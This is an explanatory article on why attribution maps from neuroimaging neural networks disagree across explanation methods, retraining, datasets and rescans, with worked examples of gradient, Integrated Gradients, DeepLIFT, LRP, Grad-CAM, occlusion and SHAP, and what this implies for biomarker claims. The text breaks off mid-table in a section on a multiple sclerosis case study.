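# Why attribution maps from brain-imaging models disagree, and what that means for biomarker claims

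## What is an attribution map, and when is it unstable?

An attribution map scores each part of a brain scan by how much it contributed to a model's prediction. The models are neural networks that researchers train on scans to recognise a disease or to predict a person's age or cognitive ability. A trained network outputs a number for each scan but does not show which parts of the scan contributed to it. Researchers therefore use an explanation method, an algorithm that computes the scores from the trained network and the scan. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2023) describes the map as an array with the same dimensions as the input, which a reader can lay over the scan. Other papers call it a saliency map or a heatmap.

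Much of the interest in attribution maps comes from what they might reveal about disease. For example, if a network recognises Alzheimer's disease and its map is brightest over the hippocampus, a memory structure that shrinks early in the illness, a researcher might take the map as a finding about the disease. The researcher might then propose the bright region as a biomarker, a measurement that indicates a biological process, a disease or a response to treatment. The bright regions often move when a researcher changes the explanation method, trains the network again, uses another dataset or rescans the same person, and how much this matters depends on why they moved.

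### Scans, regions and predictors

Structural magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) records the brain's anatomy, including grey matter, white matter and the ventricles (fluid-filled cavities that widen as surrounding tissue shrinks). Functional MRI records changes in blood oxygen over several minutes while the person rests or does a task. Blood flow rises where neurons are active, so the recording is an indirect measure of brain activity. Researchers often use it to compute functional connectivity, the correlation over time between the activity of two regions.

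A scan consists of voxels, small cubes that each hold a brightness value. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (Siegel, Cole and colleagues, 2025) analysed structural scans with voxels measuring one millimetre on each side, and a brain fills more than a million of them. Single voxels are hard to match between people, so researchers usually pool them into atlas regions, named parts of the brain whose borders a standard atlas sets. The number of regions varies between atlases. *MAC-Net* (Rahman, Orka and colleagues, 2026) averaged activity within each of 94 regions, while *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction* (Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used 200 regions, which form 19,900 pairs, with one connectivity value per pair for each person. An attribution map can carry a score for each voxel, region or connection.

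Two cohorts supply many of the scans. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) has followed volunteers at many research centres since 2004 to validate biomarkers for clinical trials. UK Biobank has scanned 100,000 of its 500,000 volunteers from the British general population, and in 2022 it began a project to rescan 60,000 of them.

The predictor is the trained network that the map explains, and it is either a classifier or a regression model. A classifier outputs a score for how likely a scan is to belong to a patient rather than a healthy control. A regression model outputs a quantity, such as age in years. Researchers train either kind on scans with known answers, adjusting its weights to reduce its errors, and then test it on people whose scans weren't used in training. This procedure doesn't specify which brain regions the network should use, so the network can rely on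 any feature of the scan that lowers the error, including a trace left by the scanner.

### One person's map and the group map

*NormMoX* (2026), for example, presents a classifier that separates autistic people from controls. Its input lists how far each of a person's brain measurements lies from the typical brain. The explanation method moves this input gradually from the typical brain to the person's values and adds up the effect of each measurement along the way. A positive score pushes the prediction towards autism and a negative one towards control. The scores add up to the difference between the person's output and the typical brain's output. If the network gave 0.2 for the typical brain and 0.9 for this person, the map would divide 0.7 among the measurements.

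That is one person's map. Averaging the maps of all the autistic participants gives a group map. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) distinguishes local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global ones, which describe the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Global explanations are hard to obtain, so a group map is the usual substitute.

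Averaging maps across patients loses information. If researchers average signed scores, a region that pushes the prediction towards the diagnosis in half the patients and away from it in the other half can end up with a score near zero. Rahman, Orka and colleagues averaged absolute values instead, which keeps the size of each contribution but drops its direction. With either method, a region that contributes heavily in a third of patients can look the same as one that contributes a little in all of them. Averaging also cancels noise, so a group map may be stable even when the individual maps are not.

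### Four comparisons

When two maps disagree, the first thing to establish is what changed between them.

Siegel and colleagues applied different explanation methods to the same trained network and the same scans. The network predicts age, and they compared its attribution maps for people with multiple sclerosis and healthy controls. Layer-wise relevance propagation marked the ventricles as more important in the patients, while SmoothGrad marked them as less important. Since only the explanation method changed, the contradiction comes entirely from the methods.

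Changing the predictor can change the map, even when the explanation method stays the same. *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps* reports on seven networks that all classified schizophrenia fairly well, with areas under the curve between 0.75 and 0.85 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The same explanation method gave very different maps for them, and some networks relied mainly on areas outside the brain. These seven had different designs, but even one design can yield different networks. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis point out that training a deep network is an optimisation problem with many possible end points, and the same data can lead to different ones.

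Researchers can also keep the whole pipeline (scan preparation, network design, training and explanation method) and run it on another dataset. This changes the people, the scanners and the mix of diagnoses. It also changes the predictor, because the network has to be retrained. In a milder version within a single cohort, Rahman, Orka and colleagues trained their network five times on different subsets of 6,500 children aged about ten. The leading regions kept some importance in all five runs, but their exact order shifted.

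Last, attribution maps can change between scans of the same person, even when the model and the method stay fixed. Bhat and colleagues scored seven large brain networks in ADNI participants by deleting each network's connections and measuring how much the predicted cognitive score changed. Maps from two halves of a single session had a rank correlation of about 0.95, where 1 means the networks were ranked in the same order. Between visits, typically two years apart, the correlation was about 0.61. Scanner noise could cause a drop like that, but so could real changes in an ageing brain over two years.

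Papers use "stability" to mean several of these things. *NormMoX* uses it for agreement between networks trained on different subsets of participants. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), a comparison of brain-tumour classifiers, uses it for agreement between the maps of a scan before and after adding a little random noise to the scan. A high score on one measure does not indicate a high score on the other.

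A stable map can still be wrong. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes fidelity, the extent to which an explanation reflects the model's inner workings, from robustness, its stability as modelling conditions vary. For example, an explanation method that only traced the sharp edges of the ventricles would produce nearly the same map for every network, but that map would misrepresent how most of them work. Siegel and colleagues suspect that layer-wise relevance propagation has a similar tendency in its standard settings.

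For most of the tumour classifiers, the maps barely changed under noise, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.98, yet they located the tumours poorly. The maps did change when the researchers scrambled the networks' deeper layers, so they depend on what the networks learned. Perhaps the networks relied on something other than the tumour, or perhaps the maps don't accurately show what the networks relied on, and the stability under noise is consistent with both explanations.

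Maps can also vary when all of them are faithful, meaning that each correctly shows what its model used. In ageing and in Alzheimer's disease, the hippocampus shrinks while the ventricles widen, so one network may predict from the hippocampus and another from the ventricles with equal accuracy. Faithful maps of these two networks will disagree. Variation is evidence of error only if what the maps describe has stayed the same. This is true when only the explanation method changes, provided both methods are meant to measure the same thing. For the other comparisons, variation is evidence of error only if someone has checked that the model or the brain did not change.

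### Putting a number on agreement

Most measures of agreement use only the order of the scores, because different explanation methods score on different scales. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 said that the values from different methods are not directly comparable. Most of them looked at the set of top features, usually the first five to ten.

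Rank correlation (Spearman's rho) compares the complete order. Take two maps that rank five regions:

| Region | Rank in map A | Rank in map B | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Amygdala | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Ventricles | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Thalamus | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Cerebellum | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

With $n$ regions and a difference $d_i$ in the rank of region $i$, and no ties,

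$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{5 \times 24} = 0.6.$$

Top-k overlap, which Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement, is the number of regions that appear in both maps' top-k sets, divided by k. Here the two maps have the same top three regions, so the top-3 overlap is 100%. Their highest-ranked regions differ, so the top-1 overlap is zero. Depending on the measure, a paper could report that these two maps agree completely, moderately or not at all.

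The same thing happens with real data. *E-MDD*, a study that detects depression from electrical recordings of the brain, compares explanation methods over 512 features. Two of the comparisons have almost equal rank correlations, 0.948 and 0.950, but the top-20 lists share 19 features in the first and 17 in the second. Rank correlation is calculated over all 512 features, most of which readers are unlikely to look at.

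Voxelwise correlation skips the atlas and compares the scores point by point. For maps $y$ and $z$ over $N$ voxels it is the ordinary Pearson correlation,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)(z_i-\bar z)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2 \sum_i (z_i-\bar z)^2}}.$$

It is hard to judge how large a correlation between two maps must be to show that they are related. *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation* (Koussis, Pang and colleagues, 2025) explains that neighbouring points in the brain resemble each other, typically over tens of millimetres. A map therefore holds far fewer independent values than it has points. Correlations between unrelated maps scatter around zero with a variance of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of independent values. If a million voxels were all independent, the standard deviation would be 0.001, and a correlation of 0.05 would be strong evidence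 that the maps are related. If the effective number were 100, the standard deviation would be 0.1, and the same correlation could easily arise by chance.

Overlap and rank correlation have chance levels too. Two random top-$k$ lists from $n$ regions share $k^2/n$ regions on average, so random top-10 lists from 100 regions share one, an overlap of 10%. In the five-region example, the 100% overlap is less striking because random top-3 lists already overlap by 60% on average. The rank correlation of 0.6 is also weak evidence, because 21 of the 120 possible orders of five regions agree with map A at least that closely.

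Random orders are often too easy a standard. Bhat and colleagues also compared each person's map with other people's maps and found rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.47, so most of the 0.61 correlation between two visits by the same person reflects a pattern that the whole cohort shares. The evidence that a map is individual is how far 0.61 exceeds 0.46, rather than how far it exceeds zero.

### Three claims

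How much disagreement is tolerable depends on what a researcher wants the map to establish.

The narrowest claim is that the network used this region. It concerns only the model, so a faithful map is enough to support it, and it can be true even when the region is of no medical interest. *Data-driven vestibular fMRI in PPPD and residual dizziness after BPPV*, a review of brain imaging in chronic dizziness, warns that high importance may reflect scanning site, head motion or medication.

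Researchers don't need a network to test whether a region differs between patients and controls. Since the mid-1990s, they have done this by comparing the groups one voxel at a time. An attribution map is a poor substitute for that test. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues give the example of a classifier that needs only part of the temporal lobe to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. Its map would not highlight the rest of the brain, though the disease may well affect other regions. A region with no group difference can also score high if it helps the network cancel noise elsewhere.

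Calling a region a biomarker further claims that some measurement of the region tracks the disease in new people and gives similar values when repeated. A map of one network's predictions doesn't test either claim. Rahman, Orka and colleagues applied three closely related explanation methods to the same network with the same baseline, the reference input against which such methods measure a contribution. The methods ranked the features almost identically, with rank correlations above 0.996, but the researchers still described the leading features as correlates rather than definitive biomarkers. A map's value also depends on how well the network predicts. The network that Bhat and colleagues explained accounted for about 5% of the variation in one cognitive test score and 9% in another, so even a perfect map of it would describe a model that captures little of cognition.

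## How do explanation methods score the same model?

Explanation methods can disagree about a model even when each of them describes it correctly, because they measure different things. A model with two inputs is enough to show this. Suppose that

$$f = 3a + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are measurements of two brain regions. One person has $a = 0.2$ and $b = 1.0$, so the output is 1.6. The average person has $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.9$, and an output of 2.4.

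| What the score measures | Score of a | Score of b | Larger score, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the output per unit of change in the region | 3 | 1 | a |
| The region's part of the output, counted from zero | 0.6 | 1.0 | b |
| The region's part of the difference from the average person | −0.9 | 0.1 | a |

The first row is the gradient, and the second is Input×Gradient. In the last row, the scores add up to −0.8, the difference between this person's output and the average person's. A researcher who ranked that row by signed scores would put $b$ first, so how researchers treat signs can also reverse a ranking.

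Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an investment example. An investor puts $100,000 into a fund that returns 1.05 times the stake and $1,000 into one that returns ten times the stake. The gradient is larger for the second fund, which is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar. But the first fund explains most of the total, because it produced $105,000 of the final $115,000.

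Ancona and colleagues prove that, for linear models like these, Input×Gradient and four of the methods below (Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, the epsilon form of layer-wise relevance propagation, and occlusion of one feature at a time) give identical scores if they all measure from zero. Neural networks are nonlinear. Most consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which add up their weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The effect of one feature therefore depends on the values of the others.

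Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network that shows the consequences:

$$g = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b).$$

Let $a$ and $b$ be the shrinkage of the left and right hippocampus, from 0 for none to 1 for severe. Consider a saturating model, whose output rises with $a + b$ until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. For a patient with $a = b = 1$, the output is 1, its maximum, and the shrinkage on either side alone would have been enough to produce it.

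### Gradients

Write $F$ for the predictor's output and $x_i$ for the value of voxel or region $i$. The plain gradient is

$$G_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the output changes when that one value changes slightly. Software calculates the gradient for every voxel in one backward pass through the network. Many published maps show only its absolute value.

In the saturating model, both gradients are zero because a slight change in either hippocampus leaves the output at its maximum. A gradient map would correctly show the effect of small changes, but it would not explain why this patient received a high score, because it would leave both hippocampi blank.

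Gradients in deep networks also fluctuate from voxel to voxel, which makes the maps look noisy. SmoothGrad adds random noise $\epsilon_n$ to the scan $N$ times and averages the resulting gradients:

$$\mathrm{SG}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F(x + \epsilon_n)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Siegel and colleagues used 20 noisy copies and a noise level of 0.1. The result is the network's average sensitivity near the scan, and the noise level determines how far from the scan the copies spread. In the saturating model, both scores stay practically zero when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A standard deviation of 0.5 raises them to about 0.08, because about 8% of the noisy copies fall below the point where the output flattens.

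Input×Gradient multiplies each gradient by the voxel's own value:

$$\mathrm{IxG}_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

Multiplying a sensitivity by the input value turns it into an estimated contribution, with an all-zero input as the implicit baseline. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on these methods, describes the multiplication as a filter that does not depend on the model. The map can therefore look like the scan, and a zero-valued voxel scores zero however strongly the network responds to it.

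Input×Gradient still gives zero for both hippocampi in the saturating model. Its scores can also jump, as in Shrikumar and colleagues' example of a unit that outputs zero until $x$ passes 10, and $x - 10$ after that. As $x$ passes 10, its score jumps from zero to slightly more than 10, although the output barely changes. Above 10, the bias gets a balancing score of −10, but it has no location on a brain map.

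### Contributions from a baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients to solve the saturation problem. As in the earlier autism example, the input moves gradually from a baseline $x'$ to the scan $x$. Each voxel's score is its average gradient along this straight path, multiplied by its total change:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

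With no shrinkage as the baseline, both gradients of the saturating model are 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. Each gradient averages 0.5, so each hippocampus scores 0.5. The scores again add up to the difference in output, here 1. This property, called completeness, holds for any network of the usual kind. Software approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of steps at 20 to 300.

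DeepLIFT reaches a similar result with less computation. It runs the network once on the baseline and once on the scan, and records how much each unit's activity differs between the two. If a unit's input changes from $z'$ to $z$ and its output from $y'$ to $y$, DeepLIFT's standard "Rescale" rule replaces the unit's gradient with the ratio

$$m = \frac{y - y'}{z - z'}.$$

The method then multiplies these ratios and the network's weights along every path from a voxel to the output, adds up the products, and multiplies the total by $x_i - x'_i$. In the saturating model, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 while its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5 and each hippocampus again scores 0.5. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT approximated Integrated Gradients well on most of their networks, but poorly on one that multiplies internal signals.

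Two networks can give the same output for every possible scan but be wired differently inside. Gradients and Integrated Gradients give the same map for both, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that SmoothGrad and SHAP do too. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation can give the two networks different maps. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a flaw because such maps partly reflect details that don't affect any prediction.

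### Rules for the backward pass

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as a fixed amount of "relevance" and divides it among the units of the layer below, then the layer below that, until it reaches the voxels. Let $z_{ij}$ be the amount that unit $i$ contributes to the input of unit $j$ in the next layer, that is, unit $i$'s activity times the connecting weight. Under the epsilon rule, unit $i$ receives

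$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{s_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(s_j)}\,R_j, \qquad s_j = \sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + b_j,$$

where $b_j$ is the bias and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by a number close to zero. Each unit gets relevance in proportion to its contribution.

The alpha-beta rule handles positive contributions $z^+$ and negative contributions $z^-$ separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

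The choice of rule matters a great deal. Take a unit with a relevance of 1, no bias, and two inputs that contribute +3 and −2:

| Rule | Relevance of the +3 input | Relevance of the −2 input |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, with ε close to 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2 and β = 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1 and β = 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 1, so we can't use conservation of relevance to decide which rule is right. Researchers commonly mix rules within one network. Siegel and colleagues tested versions that use epsilon in the last layer and one of the two alpha-beta settings in the middle layers. They suggest that playing down negative contributions may help to outline an object in a photograph but could mislead in a regression task, where a feature that lowers a person's predicted age is as much a part of the prediction as one that raises it.

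Ancona and colleagues prove that epsilon-LRP, one variant of LRP, is equivalent to Input×Gradient if a network's only non-linear units are ReLUs. Two papers that use different variants can both report "LRP maps" even though their calculations are quite different.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass in another way. When software calculates an ordinary gradient, the signal travels back through a ReLU only if the unit was active, meaning that its input $z$ was positive. Guided backpropagation also requires the signal $s$ itself to be positive:

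$$s_{\text{below}} = s_{\text{above}} \times \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \times \mathbf{1}[s_{\text{above}} > 0].$$

Each bracketed term is 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The extra condition makes the pictures sharper, but Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it can hide inputs that count against the prediction. In an Alzheimer's classifier, a well-preserved region that lowered the patient's score might not appear. The scores also have no simple interpretation as a sensitivity or as a part of the output.

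Grad-CAM does not go all the way back to the voxels. It stops at a late convolutional layer, usually the last. Such a layer produces a set of feature maps, each a coarse grid that records how strongly some learned pattern is present at each location. Let $A^k_v$ be the value of feature map $k$ at grid position $v$, with $Z$ positions in all. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight equal to its average gradient, then combines the maps:

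$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_v \frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_v}, \qquad M_v = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_v\Big).$$

The final ReLU discards locations that lower the output. Interpolation then enlarges the grid to the size of the scan. Some researchers multiply the result by a guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail, a combination called Guided Grad-CAM.

### Removing parts of the input

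Occlusion needs no access to the network's interior. The researcher replaces a patch $P$ of the scan with a blank value, runs the network again and records the drop in the output:

$$O_P = F(x) - F(x_{P \to \text{blank}}).$$

If a blank patch represents no shrinkage, each hippocampus in the saturating model scores zero, because the other one is enough to keep the output at 1. A patch that covered both would score 1. The scores therefore depend on patch size. When Ancona and colleagues occluded a photograph with grey squares, the map concentrated on the main subject only when they used the larger squares.

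They also prove that this kind of problem is unavoidable. Ideally, the scores for any group of features would add up to the drop in output after removing that group. None of the five methods they compared achieves this for groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot describe how features interact. Occlusion is exact for single features, and Integrated Gradients is exact for all the features together. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, deleting the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect.

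SHAP takes its scores from Shapley values, a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect when it joins the other features, over every order in which they could join. Kropiunig and Sørensen (2025), in *Gaining Brain Insights by Tapping into the Black Box*, give the formula for $M$ features as

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{M}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big(\nu(S \cup \{i\}) - \nu(S)\big),$$

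where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all features and $\nu(S)$ is the output to expect when only the features in $S$ are known. In the saturating model, with absent features set to zero, whichever hippocampus joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Each scores 0.5, as with Integrated Gradients.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can score the same model differently. For a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to the smaller input. Shapley values divide it equally, since neither input can raise the output above zero on its own. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

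Exact Shapley values require $2^{M-1}$ subsets for each feature, or about $8 \times 10^{59}$ for an atlas of 200 regions, so software uses approximations. KernelSHAP estimates the values by weighted regression, and DeepSHAP extends DeepLIFT to multiple baselines.

LIME also uses regression. It divides the scan into patches and makes many copies with random patches blanked out. For copy $m$, let $u_{mi}$ be 1 if patch $i$ is present and 0 if it is blank. LIME runs the network on every copy and fits a simple linear model to the outputs:

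$$\min_{c}\; \sum_m \pi_m \Big(F(x^{(m)}) - c_0 - \sum_i c_i u_{mi}\Big)^2,$$

usually with a penalty that keeps the number of non-zero coefficients small. The coefficient $c_i$ is the score of patch $i$, and the weight $\pi_m$ is larger for copies that resemble the original scan. In the saturating model, equal weights on all four combinations give each hippocampus 0.5, while weights that strongly favour copies near the original push both scores towards zero. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis explain that KernelSHAP is this same regression with the weights chosen so that the coefficients become Shapley values.

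### There is no neutral brain

Methods that compare an input with a baseline need a baseline that represents the absence of evidence. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image and advise checking that the network's output for it is near zero.

A scan has no obvious equivalent. Siegel and colleagues object that zero intensity represents tissue outside the brain or a fault in the scan. Setting the hippocampus to zero produces neither a healthy hippocampus nor an uninformative one.

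An input of zero to the network may not correspond to a raw scan intensity of zero. Siegel and colleagues prepared UK Biobank scans by subtracting 232.55 from each voxel and dividing by 414.41. A raw intensity of zero therefore enters the network as −0.56, while an all-zero input corresponds to a uniform grey block with a raw intensity of 232.55. Applying Input×Gradient to scans prepared this way measures contributions relative to that block, even if the user didn't intend it as the baseline.

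Siegel and colleagues used an average brain, the mean of 10,000 training scans, as their baseline for DeepLIFT, but they describe this kind of baseline as an ad hoc choice without a principled justification. Any region where the person matches the average scores zero, even if the network depends on it heavily. Researchers also have to decide whose average to use. In the linear example, suppose that people of the same age average $(0.2, 0.7)$ instead of $(0.5, 0.9)$. The scores change from $(-0.9, 0.1)$ to $(0, 0.3)$, and region $a$ disappears from the map.

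Age prediction poses a further problem because no age is a neutral reference point. If the baseline is the average brain and the network assigns it an age of 60, the map for a person with a predicted age of 70 explains only the ten-year difference.

One alternative is Expected Gradients, which extends Integrated Gradients by averaging the scores over many baselines (*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, 2023). Siegel and colleagues consider a large, representative set of baselines computationally infeasible for full-resolution brain scans, although it should be manageable for a few hundred regional measurements. They prefer SmoothGrad partly because it needs no baseline, but SmoothGrad measures the model's sensitivity to changes near the scan instead of dividing its output among the inputs.

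### Shifting and rescaling the intensities

A voxel's value in an ordinary structural MRI scan has no physical unit. It depends on the scanner, the receiving coil and the settings, so before training a model, researchers convert the scans to a scale they choose. Some of these choices can change an attribution map without changing any of the model's predictions.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, demonstrated the effect with handwritten digits. They trained a network on images with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second version of the data by subtracting 1 from every pixel, and a second network with the same weights, adjusting only the biases in the first layer to cancel the shift. If the shift is $m$ and a first-layer unit has weights $w$, the new bias is

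$$b_2 = b_1 - w^{\top} m.$$

The two networks give the same output for every digit. Kindermans and colleagues argue that an explanation method should then give the same map for both, a requirement they call input invariance.

Plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed the uniform-shift test. Input×Gradient and LRP failed, as did Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline. Integrated Gradients passed with a black-image baseline, because the baseline shifted by the same amount as the data. That result depended on the shift being uniform. When the researchers added a checkerboard pattern to every image and again cancelled it in the biases, Integrated Gradients failed with every baseline they tried, and the checkerboard appeared in the map. SmoothGrad's result depended on which method's scores it averaged.

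The linear example behaves the same way. If we add one unit to every measurement of region $a$, so that $a' = a + 1 = 1.2$, the equivalent model is $f = 3a' + b - 3$, and every prediction stays the same. The Input×Gradient scores change from $(0.6, 1.0)$ to $(3.6, 1.0)$, which moves $a$ from second place to first. The gradient is still $(3, 1)$, and contributions relative to the population mean also stay the same, because the mean rises by one unit too.

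Kindermans and colleagues tested only shifts. Rescaling an input has the opposite effect. If $a'' = 10a = 2$, the equivalent model is $f = 0.3a'' + b$. Input×Gradient still gives $(0.6, 1.0)$, but the gradient changes from $(3, 1)$ to $(0.3, 1)$, so $b$ now ranks first by gradient.

Multiplying a whole scan by one constant changes every gradient by the same factor, so it does not change how the features rank. The ranking can change when features are multiplied by different factors, such as when researchers divide each regional measurement by its own standard deviation across people. In a real study, a network trained on rescaled data would usually make somewhat different predictions as well, but these examples isolate the part of the change that comes from the explanation method.

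### Coarse grids, holes and missing regions

Grad-CAM's resolution depends on the layer used to compute the map. The UK Biobank scans measure 182 × 218 × 182 one-millimetre voxels when aligned to a standard template. A network that halved each dimension five times would reduce this to a grid of about 6 × 7 × 6, or 252 values for the whole head. Each value would cover a cube about 32 millimetres wide, which could hold the amygdala, much of the hippocampus and part of a ventricle. Interpolation makes the final map look smooth without adding detail.

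An earlier layer has a finer grid, but Siegel and colleagues note that Grad-CAM maps from early layers tend to be noisy and fragmented. They also question whether the reason for using late layers applies to white matter lesions. Grad-CAM looks for objects in late layers because networks trained on photographs build objects out of simpler parts. A lesion may be only a cluster of unusually bright voxels, which a network could detect without combining simpler parts.

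Occlusion has a different problem, because blanking out a cube of the brain produces a scan unlike any real patient's. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a network's output may fall after such a change simply because its training data included nothing similar. The blank patch may also resemble disease. Fluid is dark on T1-weighted scans, the most common type of structural scan, so a blank patch near a ventricle could look like lost tissue. An Alzheimer's classifier might then raise its score when the patch covers healthy tissue, and the map would show that tissue as evidence against the disease.

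SHAP also has to fill in values for absent regions, and when regions are correlated, the scores depend on how it fills them in. KernelSHAP assumes that features are independent and draws the missing values from the whole population. It can therefore pair a badly shrunken hippocampus with the narrow ventricles of a healthy young adult. Kropiunig and Sørensen argue that this assumption is usually unrealistic and can produce wrong results. They recommend drawing the missing values from their distribution given the known ones, so that a shrunken hippocampus comes with wide ventricles.

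This solution changes what the scores mean. Suppose that a model's output is simply $a$, and that it ignores $b$ completely. Both regions are standardised, normally distributed and correlated at 0.8, and one person has $a = b = 1$. KernelSHAP's independent filling gives scores of $(1, 0)$. With conditional filling, knowing $b$ alone leads to an expected output of 0.8, and the scores become

$$\varphi_a = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.8) = 0.6, \qquad \varphi_b = \tfrac12(0.8 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.4.$$

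The score of 0.4 is a reasonable measure of how much region $b$ reveals about the output, but it is misleading as evidence that the network used $b$. Conditional filling is also hard to do well in high dimensions. Kropiunig and Sørensen describe a way to estimate it from similar people in the training data, but it works best with few known features, for example three or fewer.

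## How much do the methods disagree on real brain models?

On real networks, the results range from opposite conclusions to almost identical rankings. The opposite conclusions come from Siegel and colleagues' comparison on multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the insulation around nerve fibres. The disease leaves lesions in the white matter, and the ventricles widen. Networks that predict age from brain scans often overestimate the age of patients with such diseases, and researchers use attribution maps to find out which changes caused the overestimate.

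### The ventricles in multiple sclerosis

Siegel and colleagues trained a 3D convolutional network to predict age from T2 FLAIR scans, on which fluid looks dark and lesions look bright. They trained it on about 26,700 UK Biobank participants without neurological or psychiatric diagnoses. They computed attribution maps for 142 patients with multiple sclerosis and for healthy controls matched on age, sex, education, income, neighbourhood deprivation and genetic background.

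The researchers processed every map the same way. They kept only the positive scores, to isolate whatever raised the predicted age. They smoothed the map and divided it by its own 99th percentile, so that people with generally high scores would not dominate. At each voxel, they then used a regression to test whether scores differed between patients and controls of the same age and sex.

LRP, Excitation Backprop, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation all gave the area around the ventricles higher scores in the patients, while SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and Input×Gradient gave it lower scores. The same split appeared when the researchers retrained the network with a different random start. In single patients, too, LRP consistently highlighted the ventricles, while SmoothGrad showed little or nothing there.

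One set of maps suggests that the network treats a patient's enlarged ventricles as a sign of age. The other suggests that it has learned to discount them when the disease is present, perhaps because some people in the training data had undiagnosed or early disease. Siegel and colleagues conclude that the two explanations "cannot both be true".

### Do the maps contradict each other?

The maps may be compatible even though the two interpretations of them are not. Suppose that predicted age rises one-for-one with ventricle enlargement until enlargement reaches 1, then stays flat. A control has an enlargement of 0.5 and a patient 1.2. The gradient is 1 for the control and 0 for the patient, while the ventricles' contribution, measured from zero enlargement, is 0.5 for the control and 1 for the patient. The patient's lower sensitivity score and higher contribution score would both be correct.

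This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepLIFT also measures contributions, yet its results agreed with SmoothGrad's. If the average brain in this example has an enlargement of 0.4, DeepLIFT's score rises from 0.1 in the control to 0.6 in the patient, which is the opposite of what Siegel and colleagues found.

The scaling step could also reverse a result. For example, the ventricles might score 4 in a control and 5 in a patient before scaling. If the 99th percentile is 10 in both maps, the scaled scores are 0.4 for the control and 0.5 for the patient. But if a method also gives the patient's lesions very high scores, the patient's 99th percentile might double to 20, and the patient's scaled score would be only 0.25. "Less weight on the ventricles" would then mean less weight relative to the lesions.

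Keeping only positive scores causes a different problem for SmoothGrad. A positive gradient means that brightening a voxel would raise the predicted age. Wider ventricles darken the voxels at their border, so a network that associates wider ventricles with age should have negative gradients there, which this step deletes. However, the researchers got similar results with absolute values, so the deletion is unlikely to be the main cause.

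How each method treats negative contributions is a better clue. Grad-CAM discards locations that lower the output, guided backpropagation blocks negative signals, and the LRP variants in this comparison discard negative contributions or give them less weight. Excitation Backprop is equivalent to LRP with a positive-only rule in every layer. SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and Input×Gradient have no such rule. Input×Gradient is the most basic form of LRP, so LRP methods fall into both groups.

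This could reverse a comparison if, for example, ventricle enlargement raised the predicted age by one route but, when lesions were also present, lowered it by another.

| | Route that raises age | Route that lowers age | Net effect | Positive route only |
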